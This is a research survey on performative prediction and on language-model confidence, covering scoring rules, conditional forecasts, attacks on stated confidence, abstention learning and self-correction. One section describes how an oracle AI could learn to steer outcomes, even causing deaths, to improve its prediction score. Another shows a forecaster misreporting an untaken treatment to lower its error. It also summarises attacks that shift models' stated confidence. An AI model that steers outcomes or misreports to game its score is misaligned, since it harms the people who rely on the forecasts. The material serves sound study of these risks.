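A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody wants the forecaster to fail. Such forecasts are called performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model forecasts that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted soon, the hospital may arrange follow-up care, which makes readmission less likely, so the forecast tends to defeat itself. A forecast that a patient will probably die tends to fulfil itself, because doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. An error forecast can also be performative, for instance if a high predicted chance of error makes a language model revise its answer.

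Economists worried that forecasts could change what they predict long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about social events in general, replied that a public forecast can be correct even if everyone reacts to it.

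### The curve and the diagonal

Suppose a hospital gives more follow-up care to patients with a higher forecast chance of readmission. After a forecast of $p$, the chance of readmission is $f(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$, so it falls from 60% after a forecast of 0% to 10% after a forecast of 100%. If we plot the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, the forecast is correct where this line crosses the diagonal, because the two numbers are equal there.

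As with Oakes's source, a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere, because it can't start below 0% or end above 100%. In this example, they meet at 40%. If the hospital hears a forecast of 40%, it gives just enough care to make the true chance 40%, so the forecast is called self-consistent.

The proof doesn't show how to find the crossing. One method is to announce whatever frequency followed the previous forecast. Starting from 60%, the hospital's next forecasts would be 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. But if the response were $f(p) = 1 - p$, forecasts starting from 60% would alternate between 60% and 40% and never reach the self-consistent 50%.

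A jump in the curve can remove the crossing, and jumps are common because many institutions act on cutoffs. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students with forecasts below a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital phones only patients with a forecast above 30%, and a call lowers the chance of readmission from 50% to 20%. Any forecast up to 30% then leads to a 50% chance of readmission, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast is correct.

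A finite electorate's response to a forecast always has jumps, since votes come in whole numbers. This matters little, because a forecast placed right at a jump is off by no more than the height of the jump. Still, smooth behaviour by each individual may not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

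### Learning from people's reactions

Perdomo's theorem applies to curves with jumps, and the forecaster doesn't have to know the curve. It starts from an online algorithm of the kind that passes smoothed tests against an adversary, such as defensive forecasting. The forecaster uses it as follows:

1. It runs the algorithm on $n$ real cases. In each one, it announces a forecast, people react, and it sees the outcome.
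2. It saves the rule that the algorithm used in each round. A rule assigns a forecast to every possible set of features, such as a patient's age and diagnosis.
3. For each new case, it picks one of the $n$ saved rules at random and announces that rule's forecast.

The algorithm's guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that its own forecasts bring about. The saved rules remain valid for new cases if people's reactions follow a fixed pattern, as Perdomo assumes, in which the chance of each outcome depends only on the features and the announced forecast. The pattern can take any form, but if it changes, for example because patients start ignoring the hospital's calls, the guarantee for new cases no longer holds. That guarantee also doesn't cover forecasts that change the features.

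As in smooth calibration, a test $c$ weights the differences between outcome $y$ and forecast $p$, but the weight may now also depend on the features $x$. The predictor passes if the weighted differences average out to nearly zero. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every test in a chosen class $C$ satisfies

$$\left| \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\right] \right| \;\le\; \frac{R(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln |C| + \ln (1/\delta)}{n}}$$

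where $R(n)$ is the online algorithm's own bound for $n$ rounds. For a finite class of tests that are continuous in the forecast, defensive forecasting achieves $R(n) = \sqrt{n|C|}$. With ten tests, a million cases and 95% confidence, the right side is about 0.012.

If the class contains only the test that weights every case equally, the theorem guarantees that the average forecast matches the average outcome. According to Perdomo, Simon considered this condition, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. Larger classes can check the forecasts separately for patients over 65, or for every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

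### When the event happens exactly if the forecast is below one half

The hardest response is Dawid's rule, even if it comes from honest people reacting to a number. Suppose the predictor announces 49% or 51%, each with probability one half. The event always follows 49% and never follows 51%, so it happens half the time, and the average forecast is also 50%. But each value taken alone is off by 51 points. For a test with weight $c(p)$, the average is

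$$\tfrac12\, c(0.49)\,(1 - 0.49) + \tfrac12\, c(0.51)\,(0 - 0.51) = 0.255\,\bigl(c(0.49) - c(0.51)\bigr)$$

If the test's slope is at most 1, the weights it gives the two forecasts differ by at most 0.02, and the result is at most 0.0051. Announcing 49.9% and 50.1% instead would reduce that limit to about a tenth. But a test that gives weight 1 to all forecasts below 50% and weight 0 to the rest yields 0.255, and moving the two forecasts closer together hardly changes that.

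Perdomo's results for defensive forecasting cover the first test but not the second. They allow people's response to change discontinuously with the forecast, as long as the tests are continuous in the forecast. No method could pass the second kind of test here. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help, because people always see the number that was drawn before they react.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

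Perdomo also shows that passing all continuous tests can have very little value. In his example, the chance of the event is 1 point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. The curve of chance against forecast therefore jumps over the diagonal at 50% without meeting it. A predictor that announces 50% half the time and a slightly higher number the other half passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy, provided the second number is close enough to 50%. Even when each forecast value is checked separately, the predictor is off by only about 1 point.

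But the event now happens half the time, and the predictor always forecasts about 50%. Its forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes, and its expected squared error is 1/4. If it always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100% would give the same error. No fixed forecast has an appreciably higher expected squared error than the calibrated predictor.

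This problem would not show up in the predictor's own data. Once the predictor is in use, the recorded outcomes look like fair coin tosses, for which 50% is the best possible forecast. Perdomo proves a general version of this for yes-or-no outcomes. If a predictor passes suitable tests, no rival in the comparison class has a noticeably lower squared error on the data the predictor produced. This property, called performative stability, does not account for the different data a rival would have produced.

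Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes. But squared error doesn't measure whether an outcome is desirable. In his example, forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same error but lead to opposite outcomes, which matters if the event is a patient's death. Perdomo notes that the loss function can also reward the outcome people want, but then someone has to decide what that is.

### What a scoring rule rewards

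Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can improve its score either by being accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies how these two incentives combine.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast chance of a run is $p$, the actual chance becomes

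$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with the best forecasts at the low and high ends under the Brier score.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

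The lowest and highest honest forecasts tie for the best Brier score. But a forecaster that only minimizes its expected error announces that a run is certain. That forecast overstates the probability of a run by more than 5 percentage points, and it nearly always ruins a bank that would probably have survived if the forecast had been 10%.

Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, another forecast can have a lower expected error. Suppose a forecast of death raises the chance of death to 60% plus a quarter of the forecast. Only a forecast of 80% is self-consistent, and its expected squared error is 0.160. Announcing 95% makes the true chance 83.75% and lowers the expected error to 0.149. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for randomly drawn smooth response curves, under mild conditions, a best forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent.

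Even when no forecast is self-consistent, the forecaster still prefers one. For the hospital that phones patients above a 30% cutoff, it would announce a number just over 30%, even though the call then lowers the true chance of readmission to 20%. It overstates the risk because readmissions are easier to predict at 20% than at 50%, the chance without a call. The call helps this patient, but only by coincidence.

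### How large the misreports can get

Let $G(p)$ be the expected score for honestly forecasting $p$, now with higher scores being better, and let $g$ be its slope. Every smooth proper scoring rule gives a forecaster who announces $p$ an expected score of $G(p) + g(p)(f(p) - p)$. At the best forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, the derivative is zero, which gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}$$

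For the Brier score, the last fraction is $p - \tfrac12$, so the misreport equals the slope of the response curve times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example with the 95% forecast, that is ¼ × 45 points, or 11.25 points. If the slope never exceeds $L$ in size, the misreport is at most $L/2$ under the Brier score and about $0.22L$ under the logarithmic score. These bounds also hold for forecasts of 0% and 100%.

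A forecast can be close to the true chance it produces and still be far from the only self-consistent forecast. Under the Brier score, the distance between the two forecasts is at most $L/(2(1-L))$ if $L$, the maximum slope of the true chance as a function of the forecast, is below 1, but this bound becomes useless as $L$ approaches 1. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the true chance rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 until the two are equal at 80%, then stays flat. A forecast of 0% leads to a true chance of only 2.4%, so its expected squared error is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest 80%. The 0% forecast is nearly accurate mainly because making it lowers the true chance.

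For yes-or-no outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the misreport as small as one likes. If $g(p) = e^{Kp}$, then $g/g'$ is $1/K$, and the misreport is at most $L/K$. If the slope $L$ is at most ¼, keeping the misreport to at most 1 point requires $K = 25$. The same small misreport is then penalized about 65 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained on this rule might learn to forecast well only when probabilities are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

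This rule also ranks high self-consistent forecasts above low ones, so in the bank example it would rank 90% above 10%. Its mirror image would do the reverse. Whoever chooses the rule therefore influences whether the bank fails, perhaps without knowing it.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every response with a given maximum slope. For small slopes, the unavoidable misreport grows at least in proportion to the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes under the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast was, on average, a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

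### Accuracy without steering

A forecaster doesn't have to count its influence on the outcome as part of its success. It can treat the outcome's current probability as fixed, move its forecast towards it, observe the new probability and repeat. Only self-consistent forecasts are stable under this procedure. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. The starting point determines the bank's chances, but the forecaster isn't choosing between the two stable forecasts to improve its score.

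Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes works this way, because each update takes the outcome that occurred as given and adjusts the model to forecast it better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a trained AI could still come to steer outcomes. It might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select whole models by their track records, which favours models that made the world predictable. Or a model trained only on historical data might start exploiting its influence once it is in use and can take into account that people read its forecasts.

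The worry is greatest for a powerful "oracle AI", a proposed system that only makes predictions. Its appeal is that it should be safer than a system that pursues goals in the world. An oracle that maximizes its score by choosing which outcomes to bring about would lose much of this advantage. In Hudson's extreme example, it could improve its score by causing deaths, because dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

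### Forecasting what follows each possible response

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes giving a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. In its epidemic example, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above 50%. Infections will be few with distancing and many without it, so a single forecast is bound to be wrong, as under Dawid's rule.

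A forecast can influence policy and still be correct if it is conditional on the policy chosen. For example, a forecaster announces a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policy makers choose distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast. The forecast for no distancing was also correct, although nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

This works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables influence which, this kind of separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

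In a real epidemic, many people would stay at home as soon as they read an alarming forecast, whatever the government did. The forecaster could also make the forecasts conditional on how people react, but ten yes-or-no reactions would require 1,024 forecasts, one for each combination.

Hidden factors cause a subtler failure. Suppose the government also has confidential hospital reports and imposes distancing if either the forecast or the reports are alarming. It then always imposes distancing after an alarming forecast, but does so after a reassuring one only in severe outbreaks. The chance of many infections given distancing therefore again depends on the forecast.

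### Lying about the action nobody takes

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may not want to give it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses the better treatment, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely forecasts 20% for the better treatment, the hospital uses the worse one, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the hospital never tries the better treatment.

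Boeken and colleagues prove that the ordinary scoring rules can't ensure honesty in general, even about the action people do take. Some ways of responding to forecasts lead to the more predictable action only after a false forecast about it. They offer two remedies:

- Pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person acting on the forecast, plus a small bonus from a proper scoring rule. The payer must know what that person values, and must know a minimum difference between the expected values of any two actions, so that the bonus never makes a worse action more profitable.
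- Score only the gap between forecast and true probability, leaving out how predictable the outcome was. This is the calibration part of the Brier score. If a share $r$ of $n$ cases with the same action and forecast $p$ had the outcome, then $(r-p)^2 - r(1-r)/(n-1)$ estimates the squared gap without bias.

With the second remedy, an honest forecaster has an expected score of zero for either treatment, so it gains nothing by steering the hospital to the worse one. But it also loses nothing unless the hospital sometimes tries both treatments. The method also needs at least two cases for each action that people take, so it can't be used for one-off decisions such as whether to close a country's borders.

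Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete, with each scored by how much it beats the other. For each treatment, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster says 20% for the better treatment and the other honestly says 50%, the hospital still chooses the better treatment, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09 on average. A forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable, because its rival benefits equally. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. However, the main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment.

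### Hiding the forecast

Another approach removes the influence instead of accounting for it. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random device occasionally hides the answer until the outcome is known. The oracle receives a score only on those occasions, so it can't raise its score by influencing people who read its answer.

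One objection is that people read the forecast in order to act on it, and their actions change the conditions it assumed. In the epidemic example, the oracle would forecast many infections, the government would impose distancing, and few people would be infected. The forecast is useful as a warning, but the government can't use it to judge whether distancing will work.

Scoring is also slow. If the device hides 1% of the answers, the oracle needs 10,000 rounds to collect 100 scores, and people must do without its help in those 100 rounds. A hospital would have to withhold warnings about patients who may be in danger.

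When several copies of an oracle forecast the same event, a forecast that people read can affect the score of one that is hidden. Even if the scores give the oracle no reason to manipulate readers, they don't test what it does when people read its answers. If training produced a system that pursues some other goal, the hidden rounds might not reveal it.

A milder option is to publish only forecasts with horizons too short for people to react in time. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons for this reason. But a government deciding whether to impose distancing needs forecasts for the weeks its decision will affect.

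## A language model stating its confidence under attack

A chatbot can show its error forecast to anyone who asks it a question, including people who want the forecast to be wrong. The forecasters in the theorems computed each forecast from a record of their past mistakes. A deployed language model usually has no such record, so it must forecast its errors some other way.

### Four ways to get an error forecast

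The simplest way to learn how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that the letter is right. Researchers call this number verbal confidence. Anyone who can send text to a model can get it, even if the company keeps everything else about the model secret.

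A model's token probabilities are another source of error forecasts. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives the letter B a probability of 85% on a multiple-choice question, its error forecast for that answer is 15%. Companies often withhold these probabilities. They are also harder to interpret for longer answers, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and the model splits the probability among them.

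A user can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. If seven of the ten answers agree, the estimated chance of error is 30%. This takes ten times the computation, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time will look certain.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. The classifier in Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, which sorted right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, was a probe. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers.

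A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely for the same answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal signal for whether it is right and its signal for the confidence it will state point in unrelated directions. A model may therefore contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence leaves out.

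### Calibration without an attacker

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

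A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but got only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Someone who gave their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question would score 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. The volunteer improved on this baseline by 0.103, while Gemini improved on it by only 0.040, which suggests that the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

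The same Gemini model looks far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs computes a calibration error there from each model's stated confidence, as a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results for the four most accurate models on 1 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
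|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

A model with Gemini's accuracy would have about the same error if it claimed 97% confidence in every answer. Part of the explanation is that the organizers tried candidate questions on leading models of the time and kept those the models failed, much as an examiner with a copy of the learner would. Later models share many of the same weaknesses, so the exam probably still contains an unusual number of questions on which they are overconfident.

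Models can also choose questions they are overconfident about. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and succeeded 10.3% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 61.7% would have scored 0.357, so the differences between its forecasts carried almost no information. Letting the model choose widens the gap between its confidence and its success rate, because it tends to pick conjectures whose difficulty it underestimates.

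### What training and grading reward

Training a language model to predict text tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Later training based on people's ratings of its answers can undo that calibration. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, OpenAI's 2023 measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training and less so afterwards.

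In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the first part of this pattern to the prediction stage. If a model could lower its training loss just by making all its confident predictions a little less confident, training would already have made that change. They attribute much of the later overconfidence to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

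Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 70%, a wrong answer costs 2.33 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects to lose a third of a point by answering, and does better to abstain. This rewards a model for knowing which side of the threshold it is on, though not for stating an exact probability, as the Brier score does.

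### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can change the confidence a model states. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets: medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now old. The attacker sees only what the model writes. It tries small changes to the prompt and keeps those that lower the stated confidence while leaving the meaning roughly the same.

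One family of attacks rewrites each question separately, with synonyms, typos, or swapped and missing words. Replacing words with synonyms lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points on average, and a mixture of substitutions, swaps and deletions lowered it by 7.6. Confidence did not fall on most questions, but where it did, the drop was about 18 points. The mixture also changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones. Larger models were less affected. The same attack lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13% of its right answers.

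The other family of attacks searches for a single string that lowers confidence on any question. The attacker adds it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, so it affects every later user. Against Llama-3-8B, these strings lowered confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 points in the worst case, compared with 0.3 points for random words about uncertainty. They changed 56% of the correct answers, but the random words changed 45%, so this model's answers were easy to change even without a search. Against GPT-3.5, confidence dropped by only 1.6 points on average.

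A model should become less confident when a garbled question makes a mistake more likely. But Obadinma and Zhu found that the attacked models were noticeably underconfident, so many of the drops in confidence were unjustified. In other cases, confidence fell too little. Attacks from an existing collection, designed to cause wrong answers without regard to confidence, reduced accuracy while stated confidence fell by at most 5%. This is more dangerous for someone who relies on the forecasts, because the model makes more mistakes with almost no warning.

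Another experiment suggests that these models' stated confidence was hard to move partly because it depended so little on the question. Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of each question one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. But confidence shifted a great deal when the prompt explicitly told the models to be more or less confident.

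The defences Obadinma and Zhu tried against the added strings worked poorly:

- Paraphrasing the prompt before the model sees it sometimes made things worse. In one test on Llama-3-8B, paraphrasing lowered average confidence by 5 points on harmless prompts and by 24 points on attacked ones. Without paraphrasing, the strings had lowered it by less than 2 points when the model was asked in the same way.
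- SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the prompt, changed the stated confidence on 71% to 100% of harmless prompts.
- Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts in most tests.

Attackers can target a model's confidence even when it is read from inside the model. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks on four models that answer questions about images. The attacker alters the image to try to change the confidence without changing the answer. The attacks target seven ways of reading confidence, including probes. Such an attack is hard for a user to notice because the answer looks the same as before.

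Attackers can argue with a language model instead of altering words or images. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but was extremely susceptible to users who flatly contradicted it.

### Why the theorems give no protection

The randomized forecaster described earlier stays calibrated against an adversary far more powerful than any of these attackers. Typos don't affect its forecasts because it doesn't use the text of the question. A language model uses that text to tell easy questions from hard ones, so an attacker can influence the model's forecast through it.

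The most important difference is feedback. A deployed model usually answers a query and never learns whether it was right. Its next forecast is the same as it would have been if every earlier answer had turned out the other way. (A company can collect outcomes and recalibrate the forecasts itself, but that is a separate system.)

Without feedback, no forecaster can have a guarantee on all sequences, and the proof takes a few lines. Compare two sequences of T rounds with the same questions, one in which every answer is wrong and one in which every answer is right. The forecaster can't tell them apart, so its forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_T$ have the same distribution in both. The calibration error is at least the gap between the total number of mistakes and the total predicted, which is $\sum (1-p_t)$ in the first case and $\sum p_t$ in the second. Therefore

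$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{calerr} \mid \text{all wrong}] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{calerr} \mid \text{all right}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right] = T$$

The expected error is T/2 or more in at least one of the two cases. Dawid's adversary forces the same bound on deterministic forecasters, but this adversary doesn't have to see any forecasts or react to anything, and randomizing doesn't help. Smoothed tests don't help either, because they also allow a checker to weight every round equally.

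A real attacker can choose its questions as the examiner with a copy of the learner did, though it can't make every answer wrong at will. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can run a copy and test as many questions as it likes in private. Otherwise it can test them on the company's service, as in Obadinma and Zhu's attacks, but this costs money and may attract attention.

The randomness in a language model's output isn't the kind that balances past errors, and it may even help the attacker. On questions about common misconceptions, the mixed word changes lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence by an average of 4 points when the model reasoned once about each question, and by 11 points when it reasoned several times with random sampling and averaged the results. One likely reason is that an attacker who tries many versions of a question can keep one on which the model happened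 to state low confidence.

The remaining calibration is on a fixed distribution of questions. It lasts only as long as people keep asking the same kind of questions, and an attacker asks a different kind.

### Abstaining from suspicious questions

A learner that can't forecast its errors on an attacker's questions might instead decline to answer them. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proved that this can work even when the learner never finds out which questions came from the attacker. Their game makes four assumptions:

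1. Ordinary inputs are independent draws from one distribution. In any round, the adversary may replace the ordinary input with one of its own, as often as it likes, but must decide to do so before seeing the ordinary one.
2. Every input has a correct yes-or-no label, given by a fixed rule from a known class. The adversary chooses inputs but can't falsify labels.
3. The learner says yes, says no, or abstains.
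4. It then sees the correct label.

A wrong answer counts as a mistake on any input, but an abstention counts against the learner only on ordinary inputs, not on those the adversary supplied.

Suppose a lab reading between 0 and 1 indicates a disease if it is above some unknown cutoff. If the learner had to answer every time, the adversary could make it wrong in every round by always submitting the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still be. If all the readings were random, the learner would soon locate the cutoff well enough to make few mistakes.

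Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a better algorithm for this case. If ordinary readings are spread evenly and the game lasts a million rounds, the learner answers while the uncertain range is wide, and each mistake at the midpoint halves the range. After 20 such mistakes, the range is less than a millionth wide. An ordinary reading will then fall into it less than once in a million rounds on average, so the learner can abstain at the midpoint from then on.

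For more complicated rules, the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For cutoffs, $d$ is 1, because no cutoff labels a lower reading positive and a higher one negative. The 2023 algorithm makes on the order of $d^2 \log T$ errors in T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduce the number of mistakes to at most

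$$\frac{d\,\log(1+T)}{\log(4/3)}$$

with an expected two abstentions or fewer on ordinary inputs. For a million rounds, that is 48 mistakes for each unit of $d$, however many inputs the adversary injects.

Learners rarely know the distribution of ordinary inputs, which makes the problem much harder because an unfamiliar input could be an attack or a rare ordinary case. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs a source on which every learner makes an expected total of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ errors over $T$ rounds, even with a VC dimension of 1. In each round, abstaining has a chance of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of rejecting an ordinary input, and answering has at least a similar chance of being wrong.

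*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every class with a finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution, provided the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. It keeps both kinds of error to about $T^{3/4}$, or 32,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. By November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues had lowered this to order $\sqrt{dT}$, about 1,000 for $d = 1$, and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Against adversaries that react to the learner, they have similar results only for classes with additional structure, such as linear rules.

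*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption that labels follow a rule. The adversary may label every input as it likes, and the paper compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best single rule in the class. Before each block of rounds, the algorithm encloses every rule in the class between a stricter rule and a looser one that agree on all inputs from earlier blocks. In each round it draws one such pair at random, favouring pairs that have made few mistakes in the block, and abstains if the pair's two rules disagree about the new input. For suitable classes, over $T$ rounds, it makes at most about $T^{2/3}$ more mistakes than the best rule and abstains on ordinary inputs at most about that many times.

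The original game partly fits a language model under attack. A reworded question keeps its correct answer, as the game requires. There is no penalty for abstaining on an attacker's inputs, so attackers do no harm by making the model unsure only of the questions they ask. A string in the system prompt does harm because it also makes the model unsure of ordinary users' questions.

Other assumptions fit language models poorly. The VC dimension $d$ of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters. If $d$ is a million, the bound of 48 mistakes per unit of $d$ allows 48 million mistakes in a million rounds, which guarantees nothing. The learner also needs feedback. Blanchard and colleagues show that it can do without the correct label after it abstains, but not after it answers. Their example is a computer that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work before the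 condition has been evaluated. The correct result is available moments later, whereas a chatbot that has given medical advice may never get feedback on whether the advice was right.

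## A language model checking and correcting its own answers

A language model can check its answer before anyone sees it, even without feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the model answers a question, is told to look for mistakes, and answers again with no new information. The second answer may fix a mistake or introduce one, so the system needs a way to determine when to request a second answer.

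### When a second pass helps

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong. A revision repairs a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. The revision then changes the expected accuracy by

$$pg - (1-p)h = (g+h)\left(p - \frac{h}{g+h}\right)$$

So revising helps only when $p$ is above $h/(g+h)$. With $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, the threshold is 25%.

The formula also shows how much miscalibration reduces accuracy. If a learner forecasts a 35% chance of error for answers that are wrong 15% of the time, it revises them and loses 4 points of accuracy. If it forecasts 15% for answers that are wrong 40% of the time, it doesn't revise them and misses a gain of 6 points. Forecasting 90% instead of 40% makes no difference here, because the learner revises the answers either way.

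Sorting matters as well as calibration. Learner B from the first example, which forecasts 40% for every answer, revises them all and gains 6 points. Learner A revises only the half with a 60% chance of error and gains 7.

If $g$ and $h$ stay the same, repeated revision moves the error rate toward the threshold. With the numbers above, one pass over answers with a 5% error rate raises it to 13%, and further passes bring it closer to 25%. Checking every answer therefore does more harm to an accurate model than to a less accurate one. In practice $g$ and $h$ vary between questions, and the answers to which a model assigns the lowest confidence may be the ones it is least able to correct.

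### When the forecast triggers the revision

An error forecast that triggers a revision is performative, like the hospital's forecasts of readmission. In an example made up for this report, a system revises any answer with a reported error forecast above 25%. One answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, and this time $g = 0.8$ and $h = 0.1$.

If the model reports a chance of error above 25%, the system revises the answer, and the chance that the final answer is wrong falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 14%. If the model reports 25% or less, the system leaves the answer alone, and the chance stays at 40%. No report can therefore match the chance that the final answer is wrong.

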